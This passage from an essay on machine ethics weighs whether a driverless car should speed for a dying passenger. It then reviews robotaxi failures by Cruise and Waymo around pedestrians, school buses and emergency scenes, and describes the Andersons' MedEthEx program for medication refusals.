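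Detection with weighing is the only one of these designs that clearly needs functional morality. Goodall cites Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton of Stanford University, who argued against writing traffic laws into software as hard constraints because drivers seem to weigh most laws against other goals. He also describes a 2014 Google patent for deciding whether a car should change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light. The car gives each possible outcome a likelihood and a positive or negative value, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. It changes lanes if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks by a reasonable margin. The same method would work for deciding whether to speed to hospital if anyone knew the likelihoods and values to use.

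### What 20 km/h costs and saves

Driving the ten kilometres takes 12 minutes at 50 km/h and about 8.6 minutes at 70 km/h, so speeding saves roughly 3.4 minutes on an open road. In a town, traffic lights and queues would remove much of that saving.

The usual estimate of the danger comes from the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed by studying how crashes changed when speeds did. In this model, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of the traffic's average speed. Going from 50 to 70 km/h multiplies the speed by 1.4, and therefore fatal crashes by 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. Later estimates of the exponent vary considerably. Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, put it at about 2.6 for urban roads in 2009, with wide uncertainty, which would give a factor of 2.4. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety at the aggregate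 and individual levels* (2019), Elvik and colleagues arrived at about 5.5 across roads in general, which would give 6.4. Four is a sensible middle value, but the 3.8 is only approximate.

A bigger problem is that the power model describes all the traffic on a road speeding up together, whereas here one car does 70 km/h while the rest do 50. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden et al., 1997) compared individual cars in crashes that sent someone to hospital, in 60 km/h zones in Adelaide, with cars that passed the same places without crashing. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60. By that rule, a car going 20 km/h over the limit would be about 16 times as likely to crash. Some of this increase may come from the habits of people who drive that fast, which a driverless car would not share. But its quick reactions would not shorten its braking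 distance, which grows with the square of the speed and so nearly doubles between 50 and 70 km/h.

A tiny risk can still be small after being multiplied by 16. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017) cites an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, a ten-kilometre drive carries about a 1 in 15 million chance of killing someone. Speeding adds about 1 in 5 million if it multiplies the risk by 3.8, and about 1 in a million if it multiplies it by 16. These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the national rate mixes motorways with town streets and careful drivers with drunk ones.

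How much 3.4 minutes are worth depends on what is wrong with the passenger. The extreme case is cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Larsen and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting survival from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, fitted a simple formula to 1,667 patients in King County, Washington, all of whom had a heart rhythm that an electric shock can correct:

survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × (minutes to CPR) − 1.1 × (minutes to the first shock) − 2.1 × (minutes to advanced care)

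If nobody treats the passenger during the drive, each of these delays equals the length of the journey. Survival is then about 1 per cent after 12 minutes and about 20 per cent after 8.6, so speeding greatly improves the odds. But if the car stops, another passenger starts CPR within a minute, and an ambulance crew arrives after eight minutes with a defibrillator and advanced care, the formula gives about 39 per cent. A car that could only respond to the collapse by accelerating would have detected the right feature but, if anyone else was on board, responded in the worse way.

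Most emergencies are less urgent than that. *The relationship between distance to hospital and patient mortality in emergencies* (Nicholl et al., 2007) covers more than 10,000 people whom English ambulances took to hospital with potentially life-threatening conditions other than cardiac arrest. An extra ten kilometres to hospital was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in mortality. If those ten kilometres took ten minutes, saving 3.4 minutes would prevent about a third of a percentage point of deaths, or one death per 300 patients. This is a rough conversion from an observational study, and people who live far from hospitals may differ in other ways. Still, one in 300 is thousands of times larger than the added risk of a fatal crash. In a real emergency the case for speeding is strong, even though some of the risk falls on strangers who gain nothing from it.

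### When an exception is worth granting

A car can't know for certain that an emergency is real, so designers have to consider every trip on which the exception might apply. Let p be the share of trips that are emergencies, h the share of emergencies the car detects, and f the share of ordinary trips on which it wrongly reports one. Let B be the benefit of speeding in a real emergency and C the harm of speeding when there is none. Allowing the exception pays, on average, if

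p·h·B > (1 − p)·f·C

The left side is the expected gain per trip from emergencies, and the right side is the expected loss per trip from false alarms. For illustration, suppose that one trip in 10,000 is an emergency (p = 0.0001), that the car detects 90 per cent of emergencies (h = 0.9), and that it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary trips (f = 0.01). Then B must be more than about 111 times C. The car would also speed for about 111 healthy passengers for every dying one, so it would look like a very poor detector.

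It would still be worth having. The estimates above put B at a 1 in 300 chance of saving a life, and C between 1 in 5 million and 1 in a million. That makes B at least 3,000 times C, far more than the 111 times required. So the errors of a moderately good sensor are a weak argument for a rigid limit.

Misuse by passengers is a greater threat to the exception. If pressing an emergency button makes the ride quicker, people who are late for work will press it. Suppose passengers falsely claim an emergency on one trip in five, and real emergencies occur on only one trip in 100,000. With the same detection rate, B would have to be more than about 22,000 times C, and it falls short of that on either estimate of the crash risk. Whether an override does more good than harm therefore depends mostly on what stops people from misusing it, so it matters who inspects the log.

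The formula also implies that engineers should focus more on reducing false alarms than on improving detection. In the original illustration, perfect detection would lower the requirement only from 111 to 100, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would lower it to 11. A miss is terrible for the passenger, but it leaves her no worse off than under the rigid rule.

A car that weighed costs and benefits on every trip would have a different fault. Goodall reports that the US Department of Transportation recommended spending $9.1 million to prevent a death and valued personal travel time at $26.44 an hour. At those prices, 3.4 minutes are worth about $1.50 to a healthy passenger, and an added 1 in 5 million risk of a death costs about $1.75. So the car would keep to the limit, but only because the added risk costs about 25 cents more than the time saved is worth. With Elvik's urban exponent,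 the added risk would cost less than a dollar, and the car would speed on every journey. Counting injuries might well reverse that result, but a limit that depends on such small differences wouldn't reliably constrain the car. Designers could avoid this by letting the car weigh costs and benefits only after it has detected an emergency, which would make the limit a defeasible rule rather than just another cost.

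Goodall himself doubted this kind of calculation, partly because a typical American driver crashes only about once in 160,000 miles, so it will take a long time to gather reliable crash probabilities for each kind of situation. He also thought that counting lives and wasted time leaves out much of what is at stake. A car that valued every life equally would penalize motorcyclists for wearing full protective gear, because it would give more room to a rider without a helmet, who is less likely to survive a crash.

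### Speed limiters and driverless cars in practice

Regulators have mostly let drivers decide when to exceed the speed limit. The European Union has required a system called intelligent speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system determines the limit from digital maps, cameras that read road signs, or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, it warns them with a sound or vibration, pushes back through the accelerator pedal, or slows the car. Under the regulation, drivers must still be able to go faster than the speed the system prompts. They can also switch it off, but it turns back on the next time they start the car.

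A European parent with a sick child can therefore exceed the limit by pressing harder on the pedal. The car needs no information about the child, and the driver doesn't have to justify herself to anyone beforehand. The drawback is that a driver who merely likes speed can do the same.

Heavy lorries in the EU have a much stricter limiter, which holds them to about 90 km/h whatever the driver wants. The heaviest lorries have had one since the 1990s. These limiters respond only to the lorry's own speed, so they don't stop a lorry from passing a school at 80 km/h. But they show that regulators will accept a rigid cap on speed in some vehicles.

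In the United States, the District of Columbia, Virginia and Washington State have passed laws to put limiters in the cars of people with a record of extreme or repeated speeding. Virginia's took effect in July 2026, and Washington's is due in 2029. The idea closely follows the court-ordered ignition interlock. These drivers have shown that they are likely to speed without a good reason, so f in the formula would be high if they could override the limiter freely. That justifies stricter limits on the override for them than for everyone else.

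Google's self-driving cars, by contrast, were designed to go up to 10 miles an hour over the limit when the vehicles around them were speeding. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's lead software engineer, told Reuters in August 2014 that going more slowly could be dangerous. According to the BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*, Britain's Department for Transport said that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars. Google's policy was a predefined exception with a cap. The cars detected how fast other vehicles were going and responded as engineers had already decided, so a dying passenger would not have affected their speed. Google was also planning a small two-seat car that would at first go no faster than 25 miles an hour, so the same project included both a rigid rule and a flexible one.

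California's 2018 regulations for deploying driverless cars came closer to a defeasible rule. Manufacturers had to certify that their cars would obey the vehicle code except when breaking it was necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer. A manufacturer could argue that this covers speeding when a passenger is having a heart attack, though the regulators seem to have had crashes in mind.

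Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has a reputation for keeping to posted speed limits. In November 2026 this did not apply to American freeways, because its cars were not using them. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that California barred the cars from the state's freeways that month, mainly over incidents at construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

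Tesla, by contrast, has let drivers choose among speed profiles for its driver-assistance software, including a fast one called Mad Max in 2025. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions recent testing in which that software tended to speed, but doesn't identify the tests.

### Whether the limit is dangerous in faster traffic

Google's reason for speeding concerned ordinary traffic rather than emergencies, so if it is sound, a rigid limit would cause harm every day. ITS International's *Google's self-driving cars can 'exceed the speed limit to aid safety'* (2014) says that Dolgov appealed to research, but the article doesn't name any. He may have had in mind a famous American study by David Solomon, *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). Solomon compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed with the speeds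 of ordinary traffic on the same kind of road. Crash rates followed a U-shaped curve, with drivers near the average speed crashing least and those well above or below it crashing more.

Later work weakened the evidence for the slow side of that curve. Many of the slow vehicles were slow because they were turning or stopping, and turning across traffic is dangerous at any speed. When West and Dunn (1971) left turning vehicles out of a similar analysis, the extra risk of driving slowly shrank greatly. The Adelaide researchers found no increase in risk for cars travelling below the average speed, but a steep increase for those above it.

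There is strong evidence that speeding is dangerous and only weak evidence that keeping steadily to the limit is. Joining the faster traffic also makes any crash worse, because a car at 75 miles an hour carries almost twice the energy of the same car at 55. If the danger comes from the difference in speed, Google's allowance would solve only half the problem. In the Wall Street Journal example, it would have brought the car up to only 65, still 10 miles an hour slower than everyone else.

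A burst of speed is sometimes safer, such as when merging into a small gap in fast traffic. Obeying the limit then works against its purpose, but only for a few seconds. This justifies a short exception for merging, which engineers could list and test, but not driving at 65 for an hour because everyone else does 75. Lin also worried that very cautious cars might provoke road rage in impatient drivers. That is a real risk, but it seems odd to base a car's speed on what the least patient drivers want.

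The number of driverless cars also matters. Drivers can overtake a single car that keeps to the limit, but thousands of such cars would slow everyone down. Under the power model, a 5 per cent fall in average speed would cut fatal crashes by nearly a fifth. Driverless cars that match the speeders around them would prevent that reduction and help to keep speeding normal.

### The Etzionis' case for law and owners' choices

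Etzioni and Etzioni warned that a car which learns from human drivers learns "what is common" rather than what is ethical, and may end up speeding and tailgating. They concluded that there is little need to teach cars ethics, because legislatures and courts, rather than individuals, decide whether speeding is morally acceptable. A driverless car has only to comply or be taken off the road.

The law leaves other choices open, such as whether to stop for a hitchhiker, and the Etzionis would have the car follow its owner's preferences on these. Owners could set some options, but most people stick with the default once they face more than a few choices. The Etzionis therefore proposed an "ethics bot", a program that would infer a person's moral preferences from thousands of records of her behavior. If she buys recycled paper and never buys Styrofoam cups, her car might turn its engine off at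 stops. Neither the law nor the owner's preferences would cover some situations, such as when a metallic balloon flew in front of a driverless car and confused it. In such cases, the Etzionis would leave who gets hurt to chance and compensate the victims through no-fault insurance.

This argument is persuasive for everyday speeding. Speed limits protect pedestrians and other drivers, who have not agreed to take on more risk because a passenger is in a hurry. The Etzionis considered the objection that an ethics bot might make a car speed in a school zone because its owner would. They answered that owners' preferences count only where the law leaves a choice. That principle is sound, although Tesla's fast profile shows that a manufacturer may not follow it.

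Under the same principle, the car could not exceed the speed limit even for the dying passenger. Speeding is illegal, so neither she nor the car's owner could authorise it, and the Etzionis' car would be as rigid as one whose engineers had never thought about ethics. Goodall had criticised this approach the year before their paper appeared. He wrote that a developer who simply follows the law can leave the hard questions to lawmakers, but that this assumes the law covers far more than it does. In most American states, lawmakers rely on the driver's common sense and say very little about what to do just before a crash.

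In the discussion of Allen's essay, Jonathan Dancy had observed that there are no general criteria for whether behaviour was negligent, and that American tort law rightly leaves such questions to a jury. Common-law courts also recognise a defence of necessity for people who break a rule to prevent something worse, though they apply it narrowly. A car that obeys only the number on the sign is therefore following a cruder rule than the law. The Etzionis could reply that courts apply this defence after the event, to a person who had to decide on the spot, and that it does not permit manufacturers to build speeding into a product. That seems right, and it is a reason for legislators to write the exception into law.

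The Etzionis also underestimated how often cars would face situations their scheme doesn't cover, which they described as "one-in-a-million" cases. If one ten-kilometre trip in 10,000 is a medical emergency, a car would encounter one about every 62,000 miles, which is more often than a typical American driver crashes. Even if emergencies are ten times rarer, a fleet of several thousand robotaxis would probably carry a seriously ill passenger every few days. Leaving the choice to chance makes some sense when a car must hit one person or another, but it doesn't help a car decide whether to hurry. The Etzionis did say that when such situations recur, people should update the law or the ethics bot.

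Suppose a legislature did so, and allowed driverless cars to exceed the limit by 20 km/h when a passenger's life is in danger. Somebody would still have to build a car that can detect such an emergency. The Etzionis opposed machines that deliberate about right and wrong, which they described using Wallach and Allen's phrase "explicit moral reasoners". A detector for medical emergencies does no moral reasoning. Neither does the Nest thermostat, which they offered as an existing example of a simple ethics bot. It records the household's preferred temperatures for a week, then uses a motion sensor to detect whether anyone is at home, and saves energy when the house seems empty. That gives it a little ethical sensitivity, again by proxy, but it would presumably also turn the heating down if the only person at home were too ill to move.

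## Robotaxis in situations their rules did not foresee

Robotaxis carry passengers through American cities without a driver. They share public roads, so nobody can fence them off like factory robots, and the staff who help them remotely may be in another state. If ethical blindness does real harm, robotaxis should provide some evidence of it, and they do. In several cases, however, the car detected the feature that mattered but responded wrongly.

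### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was in traffic in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars had just set off from a traffic light when a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the next few seconds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using a legal report and an engineering report that Cruise had commissioned.

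The robotaxi's software was tracking the woman before she stepped into the road. It predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the next lane, in front of the Nissan. Her predicted path and the Nissan's indicated a collision, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi's camera captured the impact, but within a second the software was no longer tracking her consistently.

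She entered the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it. If the car had braked immediately, it would have missed her. It began braking about half a second later, in response to an unidentified object in the road, and hit her at 18.6 mph. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

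Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the second movement. The software's response to a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Often the car pulled over out of traffic, but sometimes it stayed where it was. The software classified this impact as a side collision and made the car pull over. Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely.

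That rule makes sense for a car with a dented door, which is safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, but it is terrible when a person is under the car. Pulling over also had little benefit here, because the robotaxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. A location error kept the software from recognising that, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

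The car had evidence that something was wrong. The woman's legs stayed in view of a side camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them. One front wheel also spun as her body held the car back. The software stopped the car because it treated the spin as a fault in the car's own movement, not because it recognized a pedestrian. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

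Perception, classification and the rule all failed, and human help came too late. Remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. The rule was the easiest part to get right. Koopman argued that the car should have waited for a remote worker's approval before moving, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation. A short wait would have blocked a lane, which is a minor problem compared with the chance that someone is under the car. Koopman suggested that public anger about stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise's designers to make the cars clear the road quickly.

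Designers needed to foresee only that the car might hit somebody and then not know where that person was. That is a much more ordinary possibility than the exact chain of events in this crash, including the Nissan's part in it. That chain was certainly unlikely, and some Cruise staff thought that nobody could reasonably have planned for the crash, using the phrase "insane hypothetical".

Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software on November 2, 2023, and said a car with the updated version would have stayed still. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Koopman thinks this failure to disclose, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. He warns that the two reports are partly redacted and probably present Cruise as favorably as possible.

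### Stopping for a school bus and then driving on

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. The lights and arm are a proxy for children who may be crossing. On October 17, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports that one of Waymo's cars had done this.

Waymo explained what happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on December 10. The cars had stopped or begun to stop for the buses. But Waymo had also designed them not to impede "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, some cars calculated that they were in the way of the bus they had stopped for, or of another priority vehicle, and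 drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

The car's perception had worked at least well enough to stop it, but its software made a wrong prediction and gave getting out of the way priority over waiting for the bus. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles to reverse that priority. The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. In one Austin incident, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted in Government Technology.

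The designers had foreseen school buses, and the rule about priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a change to a different part of the software made the two rules conflict. This supports Allen's point about the complexity of machines more than his point about open environments.

The update did not end the violations. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The August release may not have been the only cause, because Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), and any that happened before the release must have had another cause.

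One later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

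Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo car past it. So the robotaxi did better than several human drivers until a person gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained the worker's mistake. A remote worker may see less than the car's sensors detect. Since wrongly telling a car to go could kill a child, and wrongly telling it to stay only delays it for a minute, it would be reasonable to require stronger evidence for moving than for staying put.

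### Dark traffic lights and a queue for human help

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road until workers replied.

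City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals the cars got through. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

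The cars detected the dark signals and had a suitable rule, so the main fault was that too little human help was available. Suppose 40 remote workers each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a car that requests help has 600 requests ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. Robotaxis usually need help at different times and places, but a power cut makes them all need it at once, when the city most needs clear roads.

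Waymo paused its service and later gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would ask for help less often. It also told city supervisors that it had trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by urgency. These changes are sensible, but the need for them was foreseeable. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre denied that this was an unusual case, because "California loses power all the time."

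Neither "stay put when unsure" nor "get out of the way" works as a rigid rule. The Cruise car should have stayed still until a person had checked it, but cars that did this during the San Francisco power cut got in the way of the emergency services. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles addressed that danger, but it sent cars past school buses. The better choice depends on whether somebody may be under the car, whether children are crossing or whether an ambulance is waiting behind, so the car has to detect these things and rank them correctly.

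### Emergency scenes in 2026

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a deadly shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car away. The city's ambulance chief said the first crews had arrived within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient's outcome, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. If so, the car detected that it needed to move but could not do so quickly enough.

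By summer, regulators had concluded that such incidents formed a pattern. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes the rules Texas adopted, which require licences and emergency response plans. On July 8, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He rejected the claim that these were rare "edge cases" and threatened enforcement. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), however, it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for an offence that can send a human driver to jail.

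Waymo's recall reports that year describe what went wrong in more detail, with floods covered in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and construction zones in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* covers two more recalls, which the company filed on November 19.

| Problem and date of recall | What the car did | Where the fault lay | Remedy |
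|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes, May | Slowed on faster roads but might not stop | Response; the car had detected the flood | An interim fix for every affected car |
| Freeway construction zones, July | Entered them at speed | Ranking of hazards, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Waymo resumed freeway trips in the summer after a pause |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | Entered them and kept driving | Not yet explained in public | No freeway trips while Waymo works on the software |
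| Officers directing traffic, November | Obeyed a signal to stop, then drove on | Loss of the officer from view | A software update, complete by November 6 |

The recall about police officers followed a crash on May 8. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that had come out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The error resembles the Cruise crash, in which the software lost track of a woman a few feet away. Both cars needed to keep taking account of a person they could no longer detect. Human drivers do this so easily that they may not think of it as a skill. It doesn't require moral understanding, but a machine that responds only to what is in view will miss much that matters morally.

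### How often robotaxis hurt people

A list of failures is a poor measure of overall safety because it leaves out the crashes that robotaxis avoid. The most useful peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025). It compares driverless trips up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that seriously injured or killed anyone.

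The company's later figures are similar. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, on the November recalls, puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent. Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, and they depend on which human drivers it chooses for comparison. Even so, reductions this large would probably not disappear after a fair amount of correction.

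Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to Government Technology. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without a death (e^−1.09 ≈ 0.34), so even a record with no deaths would have been weak evidence that Waymo's system was safer.

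Cruise estimated that a collision like this one, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers are involved in a death about once every 92 million miles and in serious injuries much more often, so the defect alone would not have made the cars more dangerous than human drivers. That doesn't excuse the defect, because making the car wait for remote approval could have prevented the dragging with little downside. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive defended keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall record. A good overall record doesn't make a particular defect acceptable, even if it shows that robotaxis are worth having.

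Crash rates also leave out much of the harm described above. None of the 12 citations for passing school buses involved a collision, and blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes does not count as a crash. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation's similar conclusion that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also create new problems for emergency services. No one seems to have measured how often robotaxis obstruct ambulances compared with human drivers, so it is hard to say how much this should count against the reduction in injuries. It would take a great many delayed ambulances to outweigh an 80 per cent fall in injury crashes, but some delays could be fatal.

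Robotaxis also tend to share errors, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people around one car. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall had the defect. But one update can repair them all, and Waymo finished it within two weeks of starting, faster than anyone can correct human drivers.

### Whether these are just safety defects

An engineer could accept all this and still see no use for the word "ethical". Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian, Waymo's software ranked two rules wrongly, and too few people were available to answer requests during a power cut. These are safety defects with technical remedies, and nobody needed a moral theory to find them. Safety engineers have a term, "functional insufficiency", for cases where a machine works as designed but cannot cope with its situation. Koopman applied it to the Cruise crash, in which the engineering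 investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Morrison used it for cars that cannot handle emergency scenes.

This objection is mostly right about the machines but less convincing about the decisions behind them. Measurements can show how often a car crashes, but not how long an ambulance patient should wait so that a robotaxi can cross a junction more cautiously. The industry defines a "minimal risk condition" by the risk of a crash, so a stopped robotaxi can meet the definition while it blocks a fire engine. Somebody has to decide to also count the risk to the people waiting for the fire engine.

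The same is true of NHTSA's investigation into a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a parked vehicle, and that her injuries were minor. NHTSA is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. Appropriate caution is a judgement about how much drivers should slow down for children they cannot yet see. No sensor measures this, and it is much like the judgements of negligence that Dancy would leave to a jury.

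A safety engineer could reply that her profession has always made such judgements, and that Morrison treated blocked ambulances as a danger to the public without mentioning ethics. If "safety" covers everyone the car affects, including people it never touches, then much of the dispute is about words.

Allen and Wallach also expected machines in open environments to need functional morality, and the robotaxi cases do little to support that. The remedies Waymo and Cruise have described are better detection, a new ranking of rules, more help from people and keeping cars off certain roads, all of which are operational morality. The cases show that what a car can detect matters a great deal, but they don't show that the car must work out its own response to what it detects. Designers may be unable to keep up with new situations in this way. The continuing violations around school buses are some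 evidence for that, but they could equally mean that the first repair was a poor one.

Calling these decisions ethical may still affect who gets a say in them. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo how many remote workers it had for each car and how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. Waymo declined to say, according to the SFCTA. A company can reasonably treat staffing as a private business matter when only its own customers have to wait. But in a power cut, staffing also affects how long a stalled car holds up an ambulance carrying a patient who never agreed to the wait.

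## A care robot that reminds patients to take medicine

A robot brings an elderly woman her morning tablets and she refuses them. It could remind her again, wait a while, accept her decision or tell her doctor. The right choice depends on what the tablets are for, how long she can safely go without them, and why she refused. The robotaxi companies dealt with their problems by improving detection and reordering rules. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, tried something closer to functional morality. Their robot scores each option against several moral duties, then chooses one using a principle that a program learned from ethicists' judgements.

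In 2010, Anderson and Anderson put an ethical principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they called it the first robot, to their knowledge, to rely on such a principle to determine its actions. Its task is so narrow that a reader can check most of its moral reasoning with pencil and paper.

### From adding up pleasure to balancing duties

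The Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen named their first program Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, because it did what he had called moral arithmetic. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results, and recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) thought machines could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as people can, but they rejected the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five.

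The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. He called these prima facie duties, and they work like defeasible rules. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons wanted a program to learn a method from cases, which makes their design a hybrid in which people choose the duties and the program learns how to rank them.

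Their next program, MedEthEx, advises on a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care worker has recommended, should the worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision? MedEthEx considers three duties from medical ethics: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. Autonomy here means the patient's right to decide about her own care, not a machine's ability to operate without human control.

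A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands her condition and what will probably happen without treatment. She must also be reasonably free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

### How MedEthEx scores a refusal

Each of the two actions gets a score for each duty. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. A score of +1 or −1 means some harm, and 0 means none. Beneficence scores work the same way but measure improvements in the patient's quality of life.

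The autonomy scale has a +2 but no −2, because nobody in this dilemma forces treatment on the patient. Trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't.

Three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The Andersons trained the program on four of them. The scores below are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

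| The patient refuses | Scores for trying again | Scores for accepting | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that could only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
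| Simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program received only the numbers, not the descriptions on the left. A person had already done the hardest noticing by judging that the man with cancer was deceiving himself and that the man with the facial growth was depressed.

### How the program learned a principle

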